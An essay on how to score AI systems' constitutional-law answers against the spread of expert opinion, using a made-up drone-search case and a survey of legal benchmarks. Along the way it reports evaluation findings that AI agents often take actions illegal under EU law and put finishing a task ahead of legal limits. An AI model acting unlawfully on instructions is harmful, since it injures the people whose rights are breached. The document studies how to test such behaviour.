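# Scoring AI legal answers against a distribution of expert views

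## What a constitutional test of an AI system asks, and why some questions have no agreed answer

A constitutional evaluation tests whether an AI system's answers or actions respect a national constitution. Testers give the system questions or tasks, compare its responses with reference answers, and report a score. Researchers test AI systems this way in mathematics and programming, where reference answers are usually easy to find. The method fits constitutional law less well because judges and scholars disagree on many of the most important questions, so a tester who chooses one reference answer takes a side. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, often find similar disagreement among the people who label their data. One approach from that field is to score the system against the full distribution of expert answers instead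 of a single one. Whether this suits constitutional questions depends largely on the purpose of the test.

### Why anyone wants such a test

Much of the demand for constitutional tests comes from a proposal about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only producing text. In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings, especially in government, even when the person instructing them wants those actions taken. Their list of laws that should bind such agents starts with core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

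O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI agents in government because constitutional limits depend partly on officials being human. An official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, and one who dislikes an order may refuse to carry it out. An AI agent has no fear of these consequences, and it has no scruples unless someone designs it to have them. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a US federal statute on constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner could not sue it under that statute, which applies only to a "person". The example assumes that the state has very strong immunity from suit and that the agent has deceived the medical staff, so it describes a possible gap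 in the law, though perhaps not a common one. It still shows why they do not want to rely on lawsuits after the fact.

Instead, they propose a test before deployment. For some government roles, permission to use an agent would depend on a minimum score. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge and repeat that the policy needs some method for deciding whether an agent follows the law well enough. Their list of things to check about any benchmark (a standard test with fixed questions and a scoring rule) includes how subjective its reference outputs are. This matters because, if permission depends on the score, an agent may pass or fail according to how the testers marked the questions on which lawyers disagree.

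The law-following proposal belongs to a wider field. "Alignment" means deciding how AI systems should behave and getting them to behave that way, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey attempts to do this "in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". Their main argument is that law has greater legitimacy, because laws in a democracy come from public and accountable procedures, whereas AI companies write their own rules for their models with little outside scrutiny. They treat compliance with law as a minimum standard, since the law doesn't address much that matters and strict obedience to it can sometimes be unjust. They also list among the field's open questions how to deal with law that is ambiguous and contested, and they describe courts, precedent and rules of interpretation as partial solutions.

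### The other kind of constitution

The word "constitution" has a second meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with the first. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its Claude models, a document of principles that guides their training and behaviour. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe such texts as documents encoding the values of AI models. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, imagines officials at the US Department of War finding that Claude will not help them because of its constitution, meaning Anthropic's document rather than the US Constitution.

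Existing tests measure whether AI models follow their developers' documents. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that violations of Anthropic's document fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and that violations of OpenAI's fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for a version of GPT-5.2. These results don't show how the same models would treat a country's constitution.

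A developer can also write its document for the model and revise passages that turn out to be unclear, which directly affects scoring. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) built a benchmark on a constitution that appears to be of this kind and checked whether the text determined the reference answers. Given the text, a strong model chose the expected answer on 98.3% of 240 sampled items. Giving constitutional scholars the text of a national constitution would not produce similar agreement, because they already know the text and still disagree.

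### Nine scholars and a drone

In an invented case, a country's constitution forbids the police to search a home without a warrant (a judge's written permission). Officers fly a camera drone over a fenced back garden and photograph what is growing there. Nine constitutional scholars receive the same facts and legal materials, and each separately answers whether the police needed a warrant. Six say yes and three say no.

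The six and the three can disagree without anyone having misread anything. The six think that the protection exists to keep the state out of private life, that a fenced garden is part of that life, and that photographing it from the air is a search. The three read "home" as the building, and add that anyone flying overhead could have seen the same plants. The constitution's drafters presumably had no view about drones. Kolt and colleagues list reading for the words (textualism) and reading for the purpose (purposivism) among the methods open to a designer of legally aligned systems, and a scholar can defend either.

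The nine scholars are an *expert panel*, a group of judges, scholars or practising lawyers whose separate answers form the reference for a test. The drone question is a *contested question*, one on which competent experts reach different answers from the same materials. An *answer key* has a single reference answer per question, so a tester using one here would presumably write "yes" and mark every "no" as wrong. A *soft label* instead records the share of experts who gave each answer. Six of the nine scholars answered "yes" and three answered "no", so the soft label for the drone question is (0.67, 0.33).

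If the nine scholars had been judges on the same court, their six-to-three division would have been a *split vote*, which is any court decision in which at least one judge votes against the majority. That vote would have decided the case and required the police to get warrants, but the scholars' division has no legal effect.

Split votes are still a useful way to find contested questions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree, leaving no uncontroversial truth against which to judge a model. To find such questions, it uses appeal cases with a dissenting opinion, assuming that appeal judges are competent and are trying to give the best answer. The method relies on this assumption because a dissent shows that the judges disagreed, but not why.

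Some constitutional questions do have agreed answers. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that lawyers agree widely on what counts as a source of law, much more widely than people agree about ethics, and that legal systems have procedures for settling disputes. A tester who asked only about settled matters, such as the length of a president's term, could use an answer key. But a government would learn little from the score about how an agent behaves in cases where a careful official would stop and call a lawyer.

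O'Keefe and colleagues also distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is indeterminate. If the law on drones is merely hard to discern, one group of scholars is right and the other is mistaken, but if it is indeterminate, there is no right answer for either group to find. The panel would split six to three in either case, so a headcount can't show which one applies.

### Predicting, stating and acting

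So far the scholars have answered only whether the police needed a warrant. A tester can set a model at least three tasks about the same drone: predict what a court will hold, state what the law is, and act lawfully. The right reference answer can change with the task.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it intuitively appealing for a law-following agent to decide whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule. This ties the agent to a human authority. An agent that trusts its own reading of the law might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, and many agents doing so could unsettle the legal order. Prediction is also convenient for testers, because once a court has ruled, they can check the agent's answer against the ruling.

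But a scholar's forecast of a ruling can differ from their own view of the law. Suppose that two of the three scholars who see no need for a warrant still expect the country's highest court to require one, because it has sided with householders in its last few cases. The panel's predictions then divide eight to one, and the soft label moves from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.89, 0.11), even though no scholar has changed their view of the law.

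O'Keefe and colleagues also raise practical objections. Many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to reach a court, which leaves an agent nothing to forecast. Some accurate forecasts would also be improper to rely on. An agent should not treat an action as lawful because it expects someone to bribe the judge, or because the president might grant a pardon. They compare the task to what US federal courts do when they must apply state law on a point that the state's own courts have left unclear. The federal judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule, and nobody thinks they may take a corruptible judge into account. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues call predicting judgments "one crucial task" for law-following AI, but add that legal systems also depend on explanation, which a bare forecast does not supply.

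Stating the law is the task closest to an ordinary exam. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asks 15 models the same questions, without internet access, to find out what they have absorbed about one country's law. For the drone question, the relevant panel result is the original six to three. With constitutions, lawyers may also dispute who has the authority to settle what the text means. Some American theorists deny that courts have the last word. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring law-following agents in the executive branch would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for that branch. A tester who treats whatever the court holds as the true statement of the law is also taking a position on who has the authority to interpret it.

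Kolt and colleagues observe that most existing evaluations measure how well a system performs legal tasks, and that few measure whether it complies with the law while doing something else. One exception is *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which measures how prone agents are to take actions that are illegal under EU law. Another, *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), covers US copyright law and warns that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of legal limits. If that is right, a high score for stating the law is weak evidence that a system will obey it.

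The reference answer for how to act may also be less contested than the one for what the law is. Suppose a police department tells an AI agent to launch a drone, and the agent first applies for a warrant. All nine scholars can accept this, because the three who think a warrant is unnecessary do not think it is forbidden. The panel splits six to three on whether the law requires a warrant, but all nine agree that the agent may safely seek one.

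This result holds only when there is time to wait. If a child is missing and no judge is answering the telephone, waiting could harm the child, and the tester must decide how much legal risk an agent may take. O'Keefe and colleagues think that some laws should leave room for an agent to take actions it predicts may be unlawful, partly because it can be so difficult to predict how a law will apply. How much room to leave is a judgment about the stakes, which a count of scholars' views on the warrant question cannot settle. A soft label therefore applies only to the question the panel was asked, as it was worded, and a tester who collects opinions on what the law is cannot simply reuse them to grade what an agent does.

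### Three positions, and a shortage of direct evidence

A grader could assume that the drone question has a single correct answer, however hard to find, and mark the model against it. Another option is to treat the spread of expert answers as the reference and compare the model's probabilities with (0.67, 0.33). A grader could also accept any answer that a competent lawyer could defend, so that both "yes" and "no" pass if the reasoning is good enough.

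The published test closest to a constitutional evaluation uses a majority of experts as its standard. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models, including 203 on the Chinese constitution that constitutional scholars helped construct. Of those 203, 90 test factual knowledge, 90 test understanding of legal provisions, and only 23 require the model to apply the law to a scenario, where one would most expect experts to disagree. The test also has a narrower aim than the law-following proposal. It measures whether a chatbot's output meets China's content rules, and three other language models mark the answers.

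To check those automated markers, Cui and colleagues had three legal experts separately label a sample of 249 questions and treated the majority label as correct. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.610, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They therefore disagreed a fair amount, though Cui and colleagues do not report how many of the sampled questions were constitutional. The majority label does not record whether the experts split two to one or all agreed. The automated markers matched it on 98.8% of the sample, but we cannot tell from this figure whether they were any less sure where the experts had split.

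Searches in October 2026 found no published test that scores models on a national constitution against soft labels, but the searches were not exhaustive, and one may exist. *The Dictatorship Eval* is related, since it examines whether models go along with authoritarian requests, but it does not appear to be tied to the text of any constitution. The evidence about scoring against a spread of legal opinion comes from the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights, US Supreme Court opinions such as those used in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), and datasets from other areas of law. The European Court applies a treaty, and although the Supreme Court interprets a national constitution, much of its work concerns ordinary statutes. Findings from either court carry over to a panel of constitutional scholars only by analogy.

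## The case for a single correct answer

The case for an answer key starts from the idea that a test should hold an AI agent to the same standard as an officer. Even if its judges disagreed about the drone case, a court would issue one ruling, and every officer would have to follow it. In the United States, a five-to-four Supreme Court decision binds lower courts as fully as a unanimous one. The dissenters may have the better argument, and a later court may overrule the decision, but until then an officer who follows the dissent breaks the law.

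An agent must be able to fail a test that decides whether a government may use it. If a government rejects an agent and the developer asks why, an answer key lets the government point to particular questions and to the ruling or statute behind each answer. If the reference for the drone question is instead a split of expert views, (0.67, 0.33), an agent that answers "no" has agreed with a third of the panel. The government could still set a pass mark for the total score, but it would struggle to say what the agent got wrong on that question.

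An answer key also makes models easy to compare. Anyone with the questions and the key can score a new model the same way as earlier ones, without assembling a panel of experts or deciding how much credit a minority view deserves.

### Whether hard cases have right answers

These practical reasons would have some force even if the key were a little arbitrary. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a deeper reason, arguing that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which judges discover rather than invent. In "Hard Cases" (1975) he imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill and unlimited time. Hercules works out which principles best justify the constitution, the statutes and the past decisions as a whole, and decides the new case by those principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986) Dworkin argued that an interpretation must first fit the existing legal record well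 enough. Among the interpretations that do, the judge should choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

One of Dworkin's examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. A young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the property, on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. On Dworkin's account, the majority and the dissent disagreed about what the law already required, and one side was mistaken. He pointed out that judges argue as if there were a right answer. He also thought it unfair for a court to make new law in a hard case, because the loser suffers under a rule that didn't exist when they acted.

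Expert disagreement does not refute this view. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), Dworkin argued that a legal claim can be true even when nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. He expected real ties between the two sides to be rare in a legal system with many statutes and precedents. On this view, the three scholars who see no need for a warrant may be wrong.

The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose theory of law was Dworkin's main target, held the contrary view. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that general words have a core of clear cases and an edge where their application is uncertain. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule never thought about toy cars, so they never decided whether quiet in the park should matter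 more than the children's fun. A judge who rules on one must make that choice, and so makes a small piece of new law. Hart would probably have seen the drone over the garden in the same way, as a case with no right answer until a court decides it.

Hart's view still allows an answer key on questions that a court has settled. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game, whose rulings are final but who can still misapply the scoring rule. An answer key based on court decisions therefore records what binds people now, which may differ from the best reading of the constitution. Researchers who score models against actual court outcomes accept the same limit.

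Where no court has ruled, Dworkin gives the tester a reason to think that a correct answer exists but no way to look it up. His judge Hercules is imaginary, and the nine real scholars could all try to follow Hercules's method and still divide six to three, because it requires each of them to make a moral judgment. This may not be a problem for the theory, but it is a serious one for anyone writing the answer key.

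### How existing tests arrive at one answer

The easiest way to get an answer key is to ask about law that a court has settled. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tests six kinds of legal reasoning with 162 tasks from 36 sources, and legal professionals wrote many of the tasks. It illustrates legal reasoning with a company that makes most of its sales in Texas, has a factory in Florida and keeps its headquarters in California. A federal court needs to know the company's "principal place of business". The Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) that the phrase means the place from which senior officers direct the company, so the answer is California. Before that ruling, the federal appeals courts used several different tests, and a panel of lawyers might well have split. A single answer key looks right here because the Supreme Court resolved that disagreement, and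 a model that gives any other answer is wrong.

LegalBench also shows that an answer key makes it easy to compare many models. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a public ranking, lists 151 models on the benchmark. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Only 1.6 percentage points separated the first model from the tenth, so a few doubtful answers in the key could change the order at the top.

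At least one of the answers is open to doubt. One LegalBench question is about where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key lists Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model got no credit for answering that the requirements are mainly in Rule 5, which covers later papers, with others in Rule 4. Vals AI itself calls the question tricky, since both rules deal with notice and the question only implies notice of the suit. Better wording would probably fix this question, but not the drone question.

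A test of conduct can have a single correct answer if its situations are designed to have one. EU-Agent-Bench tests whether AI agents take illegal actions under EU law. Lichkovski and colleagues wrote 60 ordinary requests, expanded them to 600 variants, and made sure that an agent could carry out each one either lawfully or unlawfully. They check the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it uses to operate software. Each command has arguments, such as which data to use or whether to turn an option on. A rubric lists the unlawful values for these arguments and cites the EU law behind them. An attempt scores 0 if it includes any unlawful value and 1 otherwise. Across seven models available in 2025, the share of lawful attempts ranged from 38.1% to 55.3%.

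This is probably the clearest answer key of any test described here, and Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. To keep the marking automatic, they mostly limit the tool arguments to fixed phrases and true-or-false settings, which makes the tasks less like real work. They also discard any attempt in which the agent doesn't call the necessary tool. In the worst category, they kept only about 30% of attempts. They attribute this to the quality of the reworded requests, but the rule would also exclude an agent that stopped to ask a human whether the request was legal.

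LARA, a testbed from the Aithos Foundation, lets agents do more, so their actions have to be judged. It places an agent in a simulated business with email, customer records and a telephone, and tells it to do something that would break the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. In one scenario, an executive tells the agent to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges reads the full transcript and rules on whether the agent took a prohibited action. The foundation's *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports average compliance of 31%, rising to 44% when the testers gave the agents the text of the law, an instruction to obey it and examples of the breaches to avoid. Some readers replied, fairly, that the agents had received contradictory orders.

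The Aithos Foundation had a compliance lawyer check the AI judges' legal verdicts and corrected the mistakes. It also asked whether the agents had broken their own developers' usage policies, but for that question it reports the judges' raw verdicts, because the policies are loosely worded and nobody has a verified reading to check against. Courts and scholars interpret national constitutions but not usage policies, yet constitutions contain plenty of language that is just as loose. If testers applied LARA's method to the drone question, the answer key would depend on which scholar they hired.

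### Agreeing on a method first

A defender of single answer keys can try to reduce the disagreement among the scholars before writing the key. The scholars disagree partly because some interpret the constitution by its words and others by its purpose. If the tester tells them all to go by the words, some of the six might agree with the three.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, which is not constitutional law, and rewrote them as plain commands. Five openly available models served as judges. They read real conversations between users and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

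The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models failed to agree on it in 94% of conversations. The second most divisive rule, that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, divided them in 86%. A rule on respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion divided them in only 21%. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality or free expression, and the models may have differed over whether a response that never mentions equality "clearly recognizes" it. The gap therefore doesn't show that equality is a harder idea than free expression.

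He and colleagues then tested twelve interpretive instructions on the five most divisive rules, giving all five models the same instruction each time. One instruction called for a narrow reading (close to textualism), one for a broad reading (close to purposivism), and ten were adapted from the maxims that American lawyers use to read statutes. They measured disagreement by entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. When five models answer a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 if all agree, about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

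| Rule, in brief | Average entropy with no instruction | With the most helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 |

For each rule, the most helpful of the twelve instructions cut entropy by between a quarter and a third. That is a real improvement, but the figure overstates it, because the best instruction was chosen after seeing the results and varied from rule to rule. The two instructions that correspond to the main schools of legal interpretation did much less for the equality rule. The narrow reading lowered its entropy from 0.81 to 0.79, and the broad reading lowered it to 0.75. A few instructions raised entropy slightly. On the rule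 about human control, for example, the broad reading raised it from 0.64 to 0.66.

Rewording the rules worked far better. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues gave one model the twelve instructions in turn and measured how much its verdicts varied. For a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, the verdicts had an average entropy of 0.265. When they changed the rule to say that responses must not "promote or condone" these things, the entropy fell to 0.027. The new rule also requires less, since a response that never mentions torture now complies. And a tester can't reword a country's constitution to make answers easier to mark.

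Human scholars might respond to a shared method better than these models did, since they have training in it, or worse, since they hold views about which method is right. Nobody in this study tested that. But even if the scholars followed it perfectly, the tester's choice of method would decide the case, and constitutional lawyers disagree about method at least as much as they disagree about drones. The answer key would probably become "no" if the tester told the nine scholars to read "home" as an ordinary speaker would, and it would become "yes" if the tester told them to ask what the protection is for.

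Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoid this problem by studying contract law. They observe that contract lawyers, unlike constitutional lawyers, generally agree that interpretation should give the parties what they intended when they made the deal. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then chose the outcome from four options, and the hidden clause determined which was correct. In three disputes, members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. Six language models averaged 88%, and they scored about the same on 119 further contracts.

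Even here, the answer key required some judgment. In one of the three disputes, a drinks company forecast that it would need extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it had made on a forecast or held for more than three months. Under one option, the company had to pay because of the forecast, and under another, because the manufacturer had held the bottles so long. Arbel and Hoffman marked the first option correct but admitted that the second is tempting and the clause's grammar is awkward. They used multiple choice because grading free-form answers would have brought back the disputes about interpretation that they wanted to avoid.

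This design seems hard to copy for a constitution. A model has very likely seen the full text of any well-known constitution, so hiding a clause would mostly test its memory. Contracts also have a small number of parties who settled on a deal. He and colleagues note that lawmakers sometimes choose vague words so that each side can vote for its preferred meaning, and the same is surely true of people who draft constitutions. In those cases, there is no shared intention for the answer key to record. Arbel and Hoffman similarly concede that their method reveals little about gaps in contracts that the parties left because they disagreed.

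### Leaving contested questions out

The main objection to an answer key is that it gives no credit for views held by a substantial minority of experts. If the key for the drone question is "yes", a model that gives the three dissenting scholars' answer for their reasons scores zero, the same as a model that wrongly claims the constitution doesn't mention homes. The final score also doesn't show how many of a model's errors were of each kind.

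A defender of answer keys can reply that tests should leave doubtful questions out, as several legal tests already do. *OpenExempt* (2026), a test on US bankruptcy law, covers the rules on which property a bankrupt person may keep. It excludes provisions that rest on subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so that the remaining questions have objectively correct answers. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) keeps only items labelled yes or no and drops those with labels such as "Maybe" or "Neutral". In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test on flaws in contracts, three evaluators vote on whether a contradiction is clear enough to count, and any evaluator in doubt must vote "no" to keep borderline cases out. A milder option is to keep the doubtful questions but separate them. *MASLegalBench* (2025) separates questions that contain a legal decision from those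 that reflect only legal opinion, on the view that questions of the first kind tend to have more definite answers.

Scoring against a single correct answer seems reasonable for bankruptcy or contract review. *OpenExempt* is meant to test whether a model can reason through a set of interlocking rules, and it can do that without asking the model to judge what is reasonably necessary.

Removing every provision with a subjective standard would take much more out of a constitutional test, including most of the protections that people worry an AI agent might violate. The US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches and "cruel and unusual" punishments, and it guarantees "due process of law". The tester could keep the questions about searches and punishments that have settled answers, but the score would still come mainly from easy matters such as terms of office. A reader who saw "95% on the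 constitution" couldn't tell that from the score.

The remaining questions also can't show whether a model recognises a contested question. Suppose one agent treats every constitutional question as settled, while another answers the settled ones and says that lawyers disagree about the drone. Both could score 100% on a test without contested questions, even though a police department would much rather have the second agent.

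Someone then has to decide which questions to remove. The drone question, on which the scholars split six to three, would presumably go. A question on which one scholar in nine dissents is harder to decide. If one dissent is enough to remove a question, a single eccentric scholar can remove questions that nearly everyone regards as settled. If the tester ignores single dissents, the answer key still leaves out a minority view, though one held by fewer scholars. A government that wants its agent to pass also has a reason to call awkward questions contested. The obvious safeguard is to ask several experts separately and publish how they split, but a tester who does that has already collected the soft labels.

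## The case for scoring against the spread of expert views, and how the score is computed

A tester can preserve the scholars' disagreement about the drone by scoring models against the soft label (0.67, 0.33). A model then loses marks for leaning the wrong way and for being too sure. Researchers in language processing developed this way of scoring on material largely unrelated to law, such as medical sentences and sarcastic replies.

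### How disagreement came to count as information

Most machine learning systems have learned from examples that people labelled by hand. When the labellers disagree, a project usually takes a majority vote or asks someone to decide, and everyone afterwards treats the resulting "gold label" as the truth about that example. Aroyo and Welty (2015) objected to this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*, after asking crowds of online workers to read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The workers split over a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer from the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence never states it. Aroyo and Welty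 concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it had identified the vague sentence.

When annotators disagree, projects tend to write longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that these raise agreement without improving the labels, because people end up choosing answers they may not think are right. One set of guidelines had annotators mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence about her getting away from the city. Giving the nine scholars a shared method before they answer, such as reading "home" literally, might likewise raise agreement without improving their answers.

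Aroyo and Welty recorded how many workers chose each option instead of assigning a gold label. For one sentence, all 13 choices were "symptom". For another, 16 choices were spread over eight options, and the most common was "causes", with five. Dividing each count by the total for that sentence gives a soft label.

They concluded from this that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Dworkin would have rejected that claim, and so would many judges, but the scoring method doesn't depend on that claim. A tester can believe that the drone question has a right answer and still think that nobody is sure enough of it to mark a model wrong.

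Later versions of the argument rely more on evidence about labels than on a theory of truth. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) surveyed this evidence in *Learning from Disagreement* and found disagreement even in tasks that look objective. For example, annotators differ over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and experts differ on such points as much as anyone. In a well-known set of photographs, one picture has the gold label "street" although every annotator chose "inside city", so a model that agreed with all of them would be marked wrong. The survey also gives a reason for caution, because in a large collection of judgments about what pronouns refer to, annotators disagreed on 64.3% of the items, but ambiguity accounted for only 12.6% of those cases.

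Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the now usual term *human label variation* for differences between people's labels that may be well founded rather than slips of attention. She argues that a gold label makes sense when the question is whether a picture contains a bird, but much less sense when it is whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" She complains that even researchers who propose methods for learning from disagreement mostly test them against gold labels.

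Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. That term doesn't fit the drone question well. The reply about the agent may mean both yes and no, but the police either needed a warrant or didn't. Her definition also covers genuine disagreement between people giving their best judgment, which is the only part of it that could cover the scholars' split. The perspectivist case is therefore somewhat weaker for law than for sarcasm, because the two legal answers can't both be true. It has to rest on the scholars' competence and on our ignorance of who is right.

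Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) defend *perspectivism*, the view that differences between people's labels should be kept in the data, training and evaluation rather than averaged away. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, add that the aim is to model the perspectives behind those labels, including people's views of the world. A constitutional test doesn't need to go that far, because a tester could use soft labels without modelling why each scholar thinks as they do.

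*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), the most recent survey, covers more than 110 works and traces a gradual change in what researchers try to predict. Early methods assumed one hidden true label and treated each annotator's answer as an error-prone estimate of it. Later methods predicted the answers of individual annotators, then of groups, and recently the whole distribution of answers, though few works do this so far. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that researchers across the field usually take the disagreement in a dataset as given, so a soft label may mix real differences of view with confusion and fatigue. Perspectivism is also still not the norm in practice. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which the usual approach treats disagreement as technical noise.

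### What a constitutional test would gain

The most obvious advantage of scoring against a soft label is partial credit. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6 on the drone question. If the answer key is "yes", the model gets zero, the same score as a model that gives a probability of 0.99 to "no", meaning no warrant was needed. Against the soft label, the first model scores far better than the second, which seems right because its answer is much closer to what the scholars think.

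Scoring against a soft label also penalizes false certainty. An agent that is certain of the majority answer gets full marks under an answer key, but loses about a third of the available credit against a soft label of (0.67, 0.33).

A model also loses marks for doubting a settled answer. If all nine scholars agree on the length of a president's term, the soft label is (1, 0), and a model that hedges at 50-50 gets only half the credit. The same rule can therefore score settled and contested questions in one test, without anyone having to separate them. A single eccentric scholar can no longer remove a question. One dissent in nine moves the label from (1, 0) to (0.89, 0.11), so a model that is certain of the majority answer loses about a tenth of a mark.

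Scoring against the soft label does not reward good reasons, and a model can output (0.67, 0.33) by luck. It also leaves a government without a ruling to cite when a developer disputes the score.

### From nine answers to a soft label

First, the panel members must answer separately. If they conferred beforehand, the more persuasive or senior members would sway the others, and the split in their answers would reflect the discussion as well as the law.

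The answer options given to the experts affect the score. Aroyo and Welty let their workers choose "none" or "other", and when many did, it showed that the listed relations fit the sentences poorly. A constitutional panel could have a third option, such as "the constitution does not settle this". If five scholars then said yes, two said no and two chose the new option, the soft label would change to (0.56, 0.22, 0.22), though nobody's view of drones had changed. Xu and Jurgens list wording, the order of the options and the fineness of the scale among the factors that shape disagreement, and think researchers have studied these too little. The model has to get the same question and options as the panel for the comparison to be meaningful.

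Turning the answers into a soft label takes one division. If n scholars answered and nₖ of them chose answer k, then the panel's share for that answer is

pₖ = nₖ / n

and the shares add up to 1. Plank urges researchers to publish the individual answers too. For a constitutional test this seems good advice. The label (0.67, 0.33) doesn't reveal whether the same three scholars dissent on every question about searches, which would suggest a standing difference over method and not nine independent thoughts about a drone.

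### Getting probabilities out of a model

The panel's spread comes from counting how many experts hold each view. A model is a single system, so the tester needs another way to obtain its *answer distribution* (the probabilities it gives to the possible answers). The usual methods can produce different probabilities for the same model.

One way to get a model's distribution over answers is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can ask for a one-word answer and look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other words share the rest, dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives (0.75, 0.25). This takes a single query, but many companies don't release these probabilities, and a small change in wording can shift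 them. The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can also distort them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities tracked its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam closely before that training and much less well after it.

Token probabilities are also hard to use with models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has usually settled on one side before the model writes the final word, so nearly all the probability falls there. Xu and Jurgens report mixed findings on whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement. Simple step-by-step reasoning helped in one recent study, but in another, long reasoning mostly settled the final answer and did little to help predict the spread of views.

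A tester who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model and lets the model reason before answering, but it takes more computation and adds random error. If a model's underlying probabilities matched the panel exactly, chance alone would reduce its average score on the drone question from 1.00 to about 0.88 with ten samples, or about 0.96 with a hundred, on the soft accuracy measure defined below. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. A model that gives the one-word answer "yes" two times in three at the standard temperature of 1 would do so four times in five at 0.5, so the same model would look more certain than the panel.

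Asking the model for percentages is simpler. If it answers that 67% of constitutional scholars would require a warrant, the tester can use that figure directly. Models tend to give round numbers, which is a small problem. A larger problem is that the stated figure may have little relation to the model's behavior. An agent could report a 67-33 split among scholars and then answer "yes" with complete confidence whenever a police department asks. The figure may also depend on whether the tester asks how sure the model is that the law requires a warrant, which calls for its own opinion, or what share of scholars would say so, which calls for a prediction about other people. The scholars' own views likewise differed from their predictions of the court.

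Instead of asking the model for a distribution, some researchers have it predict each named annotator's answer, then tally the predictions as they would the panel's actual answers. This has worked well in competitions, but it requires a record of how each person answered earlier questions. Another drawback is that a model that does this well has learned how nine particular scholars answer, and may not have learned much about the constitution.

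### Measuring the gap

With a soft label p and a model's answer distribution q for the same question, the tester needs a number for how far apart they are. Language researchers long used *cross-entropy*:

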